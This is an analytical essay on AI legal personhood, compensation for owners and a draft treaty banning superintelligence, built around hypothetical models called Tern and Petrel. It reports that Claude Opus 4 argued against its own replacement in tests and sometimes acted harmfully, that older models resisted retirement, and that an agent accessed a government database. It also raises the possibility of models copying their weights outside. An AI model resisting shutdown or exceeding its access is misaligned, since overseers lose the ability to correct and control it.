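Once Tern was a natural person, Hollis could no longer own it. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as a condition in which someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership" over a person. Under that definition, keeping only the power to sell Tern would still be slavery, even if Hollis treated Tern kindly.

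Hollis might reply that it owned only the weights and that the instances were free. But an instance can't run without the weights, so Hollis could stop it at any time. The instance would be in much the same position as a worker whose employer owned all the food.

The company could offer Tern a job instead. Tern would need the right to refuse it, and a fair way to pay for its servers. If Hollis paid an instance $3 a day and charged it $3.10 for computing, the instance would go ten cents further into debt every day and could never afford to leave. A 1956 United Nations convention treats debt bondage as a practice similar to slavery. To give Tern a real alternative, the law might have to let it move its weights to another company's data centre. Hollis would then lose control of a valuable trade secret.

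### What the owner might claim

Hollis would probably ask for compensation. Suppose it had spent $1 billion on training Tern and expected to earn $10 billion from it. In discussing AI chips, Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. Hollis could argue that the same rule applies to a model.

The government could answer that it had taken nothing. On Alexander and colleagues' account, recognition acknowledges that something is already a person and does not turn it into one. If so, no one should ever have owned Tern. Hollis would reply that it had obeyed the law as it stood and invested on that basis.

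The abolition of slavery offers precedents both for and against compensating owners. In 1833 the British Parliament set aside £20 million for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, adopted in 1868, voided all claims for the loss of slaves. The American rule was more just. But slave owners knew that their slaves were human beings, whereas Hollis might have had good reasons to believe that Tern was not a person.

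Compensation would also affect what other companies built. If the state paid the full market value of every system it recognised, developers would have little financial reason to avoid designs that might deserve personhood. If it paid nothing, they would have a reason to hide evidence that a system qualified. A legislature could refund training costs for systems that already existed when it passed the law and pay nothing for later ones. It would also have to decide whether Tern could claim wages for the work it did before the state recognised it.

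### Pausing is easier than repairing

If inspectors discovered that Tern had started helping people break into power station computers, Hollis could retrain or delete it immediately under present law. Alexander and colleagues compare this to a carmaker recalling a defective model, but accept that a recall of AI systems with basic rights must not violate those rights.

Alexander and colleagues think an AI system's right to continued existence is less of an obstacle to a recall than it sounds. A system could resume unharmed after a pause, so pausing it need not violate that right. Courts also limit one person's rights to protect other people, as when hate-speech laws restrict free speech, so a judge could weigh Tern's interest in running against the danger to the public. Alexander and colleagues add that a system might be more willing to comply with a recall if it could rely on its rights.

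The argument works well for an emergency stop. But a carmaker recalls a car to repair it, and repairing Tern would mean retraining it. If Tern refused and the court respected its refusal, Tern might remain paused for decades. For Tern, a pause that never ended would differ from deletion only in the chance that someone would restart it.

The law already deals with a similar problem when mental illness makes people dangerous. In England, doctors can sometimes give a detained patient medication that he refuses, but after a set period an independent doctor must approve it, and a tribunal can review the detention. A court could likewise order the smallest retraining that would remove the danger and set a date for reconsidering the pause. The comparison is uncomfortable because a patient's treatment is meant to benefit him, while Tern's retraining might be meant only to benefit others.

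If every instance were a person, each might also be entitled to a hearing. A million one-hour hearings would occupy 500 full-time judges for about a year. Judges could reasonably hear the cases together if the fault was in the weights, which all the instances share. An instance that had avoided the dangerous behaviour because of its own notes might still deserve a separate hearing.

For some systems, even a pause might not be safe enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because someone might steal them or an AI system might copy them to the outside world. A right to continued existence would then conflict with public safety. Even if states had limited that right to protect humanity, a judge who ordered the deletion of a recognised person would be imposing something close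 to a death penalty, possibly on a system that had not committed any crime.

### What the draft Agreement would change for Tern

A creation ban would let Hollis keep Tern. The draft Agreement has no rule about who owns a model, and its transfer restrictions cover chips and chipmaking equipment, so Hollis could still sell Tern's weights.

The main restriction is on further training of older models. Article II defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI system's parameters. For a model of Tern's size, Hollis would need approval to train on more than about 3.3 billion tokens of new material, and Article IV would forbid a run of more than about 33 billion. Hollis could therefore correct a small fault without approval. It could also change its written instructions to Tern as often as it liked, because instructions do not alter Tern's parameters.

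Hollis could keep running Tern under Article V, but not in every circumstance. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing and made Hollis turn them off under Article VII, every instance on those chips would stop, though the weights would survive in storage. Article XII permits military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, and these could do more damage. The attackers would have to limit harm to civilians and essential services where practical, but they would have no duty to save any model and might destroy the only copies of its weights.

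None of the articles on training, chips, research and enforcement would prevent Hollis from deleting Tern. But a ban might keep old models in use longer. Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, discussed below, that it currently has to retire old models to make new ones available. If nobody could train a better model than Tern, Hollis would have less reason to replace it.

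### Copying a model is not training it

Hollis could copy Tern's weights to a second data centre in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Copying would not change the weights, so it would not be a training run under Article II, and no limit on training would apply however many copies Hollis made.

To run the copies, Hollis would need more chips in a facility that inspectors monitored. Under Article VI, officials would by default approve sales of AI chips between member countries, although the treaty's Executive Council could limit how many chips manufacturers make each year. Hollis might therefore lawfully double the number of instances to two million. This is mostly reasonable for a treaty against superintelligence, since the second million would be no more capable than the first. The exception would be a large group of instances working together on AI research, which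 the draft restricts separately.

If each instance is a natural person, then with the same doubling Hollis would have created a million people without any training. A country that recognised instances as persons but banned only the training of new models would still allow copying, which is the faster way to create people. Metzinger's proposed moratorium on artificial suffering has the same weakness if lawmakers apply it only to research and not to copying.

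Lawmakers could close the gap by treating the start of a new instance as creation. They would then need to distinguish new instances from paused ones being restarted, or the rule would prevent Hollis from waking the people it had paused. They could also make careless copying expensive by requiring a deposit for each new instance's upkeep. At a dollar a day for ten years, the deposit would be $3,650 for one instance and $3.65 billion for a million.

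Backups would also make it hard to decide which version of a system owns its property. Suppose Hollis retrains Tern in March with its agreement, and in June an engineer starts a backup from February. Both versions remember opening the same bank account, but only one of them agreed to the retraining. A court could award the account to the version that had been running all along and register the other as a new person, but the February version would then lose its savings without having done anything to forfeit them.

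### A claim to copy itself or build a successor

A recognised system that wanted to copy itself could appeal to the right to found a family, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives to men and women of full age. The draft Agreement would not prevent the copying if the system had somewhere lawful to run the copies. A government would have reasons to refuse, including the cost of supporting the copies and the votes they might one day demand. Even Salib and Goldstein, who favour some AI rights, would not grant this one.

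Tern would break the treaty if it built a more capable successor. Article IV obliges each country to prevent forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so the ban would apply to Tern as it does to a human engineer. Tern could complain that the ban restricted its freedom of research, but so could every scientist in the field. A right to have descendants need not entitle Tern to train a forbidden model, just as a married couple's right to have children does not entitle them to train one.

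Learning is a harder case, because the draft would count it as training if Tern learned by adjusting its own weights. Tern would need approval at 3.3 billion tokens, which would take a person about 28 years to read at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day. The rule would hardly affect one instance learning at that speed. But if all million instances read at the same speed and pooled what they learned in one set of weights, they would reach the limit in ten minutes.

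No free country would limit how much a human may learn. Supporters of a ban could answer that no human can read for a million people at once, and that the ban is meant to prevent systems from improving this quickly. Tern could also learn without changing its weights, by keeping notes and consulting them, so its rights would seriously conflict with the ban only if notes were a poor substitute for training.

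### What companies have promised

Anthropic has made the most far-reaching promises about old models. In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it pledged to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about the development and use of future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

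Anthropic's motive was partly safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and when the testers left it no acceptable way to object, it sometimes behaved harmfully. Anthropic thought that retiring models in a less threatening way might make this less likely. It also mentioned the users who value old models, the needs of researchers and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models.

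Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers about its retirement were mostly neutral, but they included requests for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to particular models. The company wrote a standard procedure and published a page of advice for users.

After Claude Opus 3 retired on 5 January 2026, paying users could still talk to it and other developers could ask for access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In an interview, the model had expressed interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter of weekly essays for at least three months. Staff reviewed and posted the essays but did not edit them. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for later models. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*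 described the line between philosophical caution and marketing as increasingly blurred.

Opus 3 so far looks more like an exception than a new rule. Anthropic retired six more models between February and August 2026, according to its list of model retirements, and developers' requests to them now fail. One was Claude Opus 4, the model that had argued against its replacement in the tests. Claude Opus 4.5 is due to be retired on 22 January 2027. The company still promises to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models public again. It says it isn't doing so now because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. Storing a terabyte of weights, by comparison, costs a few hundred dollars a year at ordinary cloud prices.

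In an essay written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight objects strongly to the way companies retire models. She reports that older Claude models are often averse to their retirement and newer ones much less so, and she suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Training may be a simpler explanation, since Anthropic has written that it deals with resistance to replacement partly by training models to view such situations more positively. That training could reduce complaints whether or not the models had any interest in continuing to run, so the change is weak evidence about their welfare in either direction.

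Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. No other leading developer is known to have made the same commitments since. *Ecco cosa fa Anthropic con la sua "vecchia" intelligenza artificiale* (2026) recounts how users campaigned under the slogan #Keep4o when OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o. They wanted to keep a product they liked, which is a different aim from protecting the model, though it can have the same result.

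Anthropic could withdraw its promise, and if the company failed, its creditors might sell the weights to a buyer who had made no such promise. A legislature could make preservation compulsory without recognising any AI system as a person. It could require developers to deposit the weights of any model they retired in an archive, much as many countries require publishers to give the national library a copy of each book. The archive would need far better security than a library, and the law would need an exception for models too dangerous to keep.

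## What each rule would require of international law

A country could require developers to deposit old models in an archive, or recognise AI systems as legal persons, without any other government's permission. If Belgium let AI systems sue, its courts could start hearing their cases even if France objected. A creation ban depends much more on other countries. If 190 countries forbade superintelligence and one capable country did not, developers there could still build it, and everyone would face the danger the ban was meant to prevent.

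Recognition therefore needs international law mainly so that a system's rights count abroad. A ban needs it to work at all.

### Persons from another country

Courts deal with foreign legal persons every day. A Norwegian company can sue a customer in London without first becoming an English company, because the English court asks only whether it exists under Norwegian law. Some countries have instead looked at where a company's managers work. German courts refused to hear a claim by Überseering, a Dutch company, on the ground that it had moved its headquarters to Germany without incorporating there. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled that the German courts had to accept it as a Dutch company.

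Courts have accepted a kind of legal person that their own law lacks. In 1991 the English Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple sue for the return of a bronze statue of Shiva that had turned up in London, and the temple won. A temple cannot be a legal person in English law, but the judges thought it was enough that it can be one in Indian law.

Chesterman thinks that if one state gave an AI system some form of legal personality, other states would probably recognise it. The temple case supports him on juridical persons. If Estonia created a company-like body for an AI system, a French court would probably let that body sue over an unpaid bill.

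Precedents are harder to find for natural persons, because countries today agree about who they are and courts have had no recent disputes to settle. The nearest precedent comes from slavery. James Somerset was the property of Charles Stewart under Virginia law, and Stewart brought him to England in 1769. Somerset escaped, and Stewart had him seized and chained aboard a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1772 England's chief justice, Lord Mansfield, ordered his release, because no English law allowed a master to take a slave out of the country by force.

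A country that recognised AI persons could face a similar case. Suppose an imaginary company, Hollis, owns a model called Tern, and an engineer copies it to a server in such a country. Hollis would sue to recover the copy as stolen property, and the court might rule that it could not hand a person over to an owner. Hollis would then have lost control of the copy, even though its own government had never agreed to recognise Tern. A country can therefore recognise AI systems on its own, but doing so may affect people elsewhere.

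Courts also refuse to apply foreign law that violates their own country's basic principles, under what lawyers call the public policy exception. An exclusion law would make such a refusal almost certain. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood, so a Utah court would presumably have to treat a robot with a foreign existence certificate as an object. Idaho's law forbids only granting personhood, so a lawyer could argue that an Idaho court may recognise personhood that a foreign country has already granted. Either state could probably still deal with a foreign company set up for an AI system, because the company rather than the AI system would be the legal person. Alexander and colleagues expect more of these conflicts as countries adopt different rules.

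### Whether "every human being" could include a machine

A human rights treaty that covered AI systems could override such differences, since a state cannot use its own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has more than 170 member states. Its Article 16 gives "everyone" the right to recognition as a person before the law, while Article 6 gives the right to life to "every human being".

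On a textual reading, neither article covers a machine. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires judges to start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The Covenant's preamble derives its rights from "the inherent dignity of the human person", so "everyone" most naturally means every human being. The American Convention on Human Rights is more explicit, defining "person" as "every human being". In 2016 the Inter-American Court relied on that definition in deciding that companies have no rights of their own under the convention. Companies do have property rights under the European system, but there the states wrote "every natural or legal person" into the text.

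Other judges have let a treaty's meaning change over time. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights called the European Convention a "living instrument" and ruled that birching a 15-year-old boy on the Isle of Man had violated his rights, although the island's law had allowed the punishment since before the convention existed. In 2009 the International Court of Justice decided that a right to navigate a river for "commerce", in a treaty from 1858, included carrying tourists. A lawyer for an AI system could argue that the Covenant's drafters wrote "human being" only because they knew of no other being that could reason and suffer. Alexander and colleagues similarly point out that courts have read "man" to include women.

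The textual reading seems stronger for now. Birching was always a punishment and carrying passengers for money was always a business, so the judges applied an old word to something it could already describe. "Human being" does not describe a robot in the same way. A court could more easily extend "everyone" to AI systems, especially if many states had begun to treat them as persons, because later practice counts in interpreting a treaty. But practice so far weighs against that reading, since UNESCO's member states advised against AI personhood in 2021.

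An evolving reading of the Covenant would also impose a large duty on governments that had never agreed to it. States that wanted to protect AI systems could instead write a new protocol, which would bind only those that joined. The Covenant does not stop them from protecting AI systems under national law in the meantime.

### Taking recognition back

Chesterman observes that the number of legal persons grows slowly but rarely shrinks. Part of the reason is practical. A robot that had been a legal person for ten years might own a house, owe money to a bank and employ a gardener. If a legislature revoked its personhood, someone would have to decide who owned the robot and its house, who would repay the bank, and whether the gardener still had a job.

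International law makes recognition harder to reverse where a human rights treaty applies. States may not suspend the Covenant's right to recognition as a person, even in an emergency. They cannot simply leave the Covenant either, because it has no withdrawal clause. North Korea tried in 1997, and the Human Rights Committee responded that the treaty did not allow it. If a court accepted the evolving reading, a government that regretted recognising AI systems would have no lawful way to reverse its decision.

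Under the textual reading, a legislature could repeal its own law recognising AI systems, but the repeal would not bind any other countries that had recognised the same systems by then. A government unsure about AI personhood would do better to begin with juridical persons, which it can dissolve.

### Joining and leaving the draft Agreement

A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. The draft Agreement deals with this partly by making it unattractive to stay out. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-members would not be bound by that rule, but members could refuse to sell them chips. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members in a similar way, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Scher and colleagues would also offer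 new members security and access to computing for permitted uses.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could not easily join, because most states do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's approach to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a member, but it has declared that it will follow the treaty's principles, and it lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

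The United States and China would control the treaty through their vetoes on its Executive Council. Ordinary members would give up both the right to veto training runs and the right to reject amendments, which under Article XIV take effect for everyone once the council agrees on them. Brazil, for example, could join a treaty that did not restrict medical research and later be bound by an amendment that did. It would have a seat at a review conference every three years, but no vote on the change.

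A member that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the maximum the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the council for a challenge inspection, and inspectors could enter the suspected site within 24 hours of the council's approval. If the council found a violation, it could order extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

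All of these decisions require both governments to agree, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it, although no member has ever requested one. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having the United States and China run intelligence operations against each other, but that would not protect smaller members if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.

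A member could leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, after giving 12 months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the notice period, the country would have to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. This requirement would make leaving very expensive, which might keep members in but could also discourage countries from joining.

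### Article XII and the UN Charter

Article XII covers any country that tries to build superintelligence, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. These steps raise few legal problems, since a state generally has no right to another's chips or visas, and world trade rules have an exception for security.

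If those measures failed, or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain publicly what would end it. The attacker could not aim to annex territory or change the government.

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The draft relies on the second exception and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions".

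A training run is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept that a state may strike first when an attack is about to happen. They usually cite a standard from an American diplomatic letter of 1841, that the need must be "instant, overwhelming". A training run with three months left, by a developer who did not intend to harm anyone, would not normally meet that standard. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from making nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

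Scher and colleagues point to later cases, including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but many governments regarded both campaigns as unlawful. A supporter of Article XII could reply that the law of self-defence developed for threats a country could survive, and that waiting for an attack makes no sense if the first one would kill everybody. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but a treaty between some states cannot change the Charter for the rest.

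Members could try to consent to force in advance, and under Article XII they would agree not to treat a proper strike as aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether such consent is valid. Turkey relied on a 1960 treaty with Cyprus, Greece and Britain when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the legality of the invasion is still disputed. A non-member would not have consented at all, and could lawfully defend itself if the strike was unlawful. If the non-member had nuclear weapons, the threat to bomb its data centres would not be very credible.

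The Security Council offers a sounder legal route. Its binding decisions apply to every member of the United Nations, including states that never joined the relevant treaty. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws against terrorists acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It could also order states to stop large training runs and authorise force against any state that refused. The United States and China would already have agreed, so the coalition would need to avoid vetoes from Britain, France and Russia and win nine of the 15 votes.

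### Earlier bans on making things

Chesterman cites human cloning, biological weapons and chemical weapons as cases in which countries have set limits on dangerous technologies. The three cases differ greatly in how compliance is checked.

| | What the rules forbid | Who checks | How well they have held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Creating a baby genetically identical to another person | National regulators | No confirmed birth |
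| Biological weapons | Making or keeping germs and toxins as weapons | No international inspectorate | Almost every state has joined, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Chemical weapons | Making, keeping or using toxic chemicals as weapons | International inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, but Syria used sarin after joining |

No worldwide treaty bans human cloning. Almost every government opposed cloning to create babies, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty that would have banned only that. Other countries, including the United States, also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. The two groups could not agree, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34. A European protocol and many national laws forbid cloning to create babies.

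The prohibition on human cloning has probably lasted because few people want to break it. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep produced one lamb from 277 attempts, and a doctor with that record in human patients would face prison and disgrace for little profit. Superintelligence, however, might bring its developer enormous wealth and military power. AI negotiators can still learn from the failed cloning treaty that insisting on a broad ban could lose them a narrower one that most governments accept.

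The temptation to cheat was stronger under the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which permits or bans work largely according to its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to kill people. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a weapons program that violated it. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth in 1992. Efforts to add inspections collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the proposed system.

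Inspectors did much better with chemical weapons. They could visit declared factories and watch member states destroy their stocks, but they could not make Syria declare everything it had. The draft Agreement resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention more than the Biological Weapons Convention, because inspectors can count chips and computing operations more easily than they can judge a scientist's purpose. Its restrictions on research would be closer to the biological case, since a small team can hide AI research as easily as work on biological weapons.

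Breaking the rules on creating a person does not reduce that person's rights. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years, but the girls had the same rights as any other children.

### A citizen that the coalition wants switched off

Suppose a country called Arden never joined the draft Agreement. One of its companies trains a system called Petrel using 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the Agreement's limit. Arden's parliament then recognises Petrel as a natural person and makes it a citizen. The coalition demands that Arden switch Petrel off.

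Arden would argue that it never accepted the treaty, so it could not have violated a limit that did not bind it. It would add that each state decides who its citizens are, and that no government has to kill a citizen because foreigners fear him. If the coalition threatened to bomb the data centre, Arden could complain that the threat itself violated the Charter.

The coalition would have a weak case if it argued only from the treaty, because Arden never agreed to Article II's presumption that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The number of operations would not establish the danger either. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 operations to train gpt-oss-120B, whose weights it published in 2025 for anyone to download. The coalition would have to show that Petrel was much more capable. This is quite possible, because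 after two years of sixfold yearly progress, 5 × 10^24 operations would do what once took 1.8 × 10^26.

A better argument is that states have a general duty not to let activities on their territory cause serious harm in other states. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged land in the American state of Washington. AI systems can also cause trouble across borders. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) mentions Australia's disclosure in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. If Petrel had attacked foreign computers, the coalition could demand that Arden stop it and pay for the damage. If Petrel had done nothing wrong, the duty would better support a demand for safety tests than one for deletion.

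Petrel's citizenship would matter less than either side might expect. Members of the coalition could refuse to recognise it, as Guatemala refused to recognise Nottebohm's, but that would not give them a right to attack. Even if they did recognise it, a state may stop a dangerous person of any nationality. Personhood would affect how Arden could stop Petrel, since a pause would be much easier to justify than deletion.

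The answer would change if Arden had been a member of the coalition when the company trained Petrel. Arden would then have broken its promise to prevent the training run, and its own citizenship law would be no defence. The coalition could order Arden to give up the chips. But Petrel would not have made the promise, and if it was a person, its interests would still count in deciding what to do with it.

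A court probably wouldn't settle the dispute, because the International Court of Justice can decide a case only if both sides accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. The sensible compromise would be for Arden to admit inspectors, stop further training and copying, and pause Petrel if tests revealed a serious danger. In return, the coalition could withdraw its demand for deletion and let Arden join with an exception for this one system.

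### Chesterman's four options

Chesterman sets out four ways for the law to respond to possible superintelligence. Under the first, human exclusivity, legislators would reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, so that judges could not gradually extend it to machines. The American exclusion laws do roughly this. A country can adopt such a law alone, but the law will not stop foreign developers from building AI systems or foreign courts from recognising them.

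The second option is for states to make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines. Chesterman calls this a "neo-Butlerian" model, after the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels. He thinks it has moral clarity, but developers might continue in secret or move abroad, so it would need international cooperation and verification. His two criteria would also be hard to apply, because inspectors have no test for self-awareness and a ban on self-replication would cover simple computer worms, which have existed since the 1980s.

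Functional recognition, the third option, would let AI systems act for human beings in limited areas such as trading and logistics, but never in their own name. An AI system could order steel for a shipyard, and the shipyard would owe the money. This option is the easiest to combine with existing international law, because foreign courts would deal only with the shipyard, but it would not protect an AI system that deserved protection.

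Finally, states could negotiate an international charter with common standards, so that no country upset the others by granting or denying recognition on its own. A charter could have given the courts a rule for deciding whether Hollis was entitled to the stolen copy of Tern and whether Arden could make Petrel a citizen. But recognition would then have the same weakness as a ban, because a country that stayed outside the charter could offer personhood to any system whose developer paid for it, much as some countries register foreign ships for a fee.

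Chesterman would keep AI systems as property today but leave the law open to change if one ever showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government is known to be negotiating a treaty on AI personhood or a ban on superintelligence. The Council of Europe opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. It requires members to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't give AI systems rights or forbid anyone to build them.

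United Nations talks on AI have produced new institutions more easily than new rules. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved a scientific panel of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2. AP (2026) reported that the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and that an American diplomat said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". In July, 163 countries sent delegations to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, the main themes included human rights, the protection of children and help for countries that lack computing power. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

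AI was mentioned in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents.

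The draft Agreement most needs the support of China and the United States, which disagreed at that meeting. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator. The day before, in his General Assembly speech, Donald Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China's ambassador called at the meeting for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation, but Xi Jinping had dismissed Amodei's call for slower development.

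Many other countries are more worried about being left out. On 24 November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the resolution opposes monopolies in AI and calls for wider access for developing countries. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to the Russian news agency TASS. The full Assembly is due to consider the resolution in December. Governments with these priorities might resist a treaty that gathered the world's AI chips under American and Chinese supervision, unless it also gave them more computing power.

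The same day, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared methods of checking their risks. He also wanted a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such a framework would be compatible with a ban but not require one.

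The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one has "Super Intelligence" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Trump prefers that name for all AI. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence would therefore first have to define it, so that both sides could be sure they were discussing the same thing.

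In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so other countries have no text to hold either government to.

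The incident channel resembles one of the early steps MIRI recommends toward its treaty. Neither government is known to have agreed to the other steps, such as exchanging regular reports on their most capable systems.
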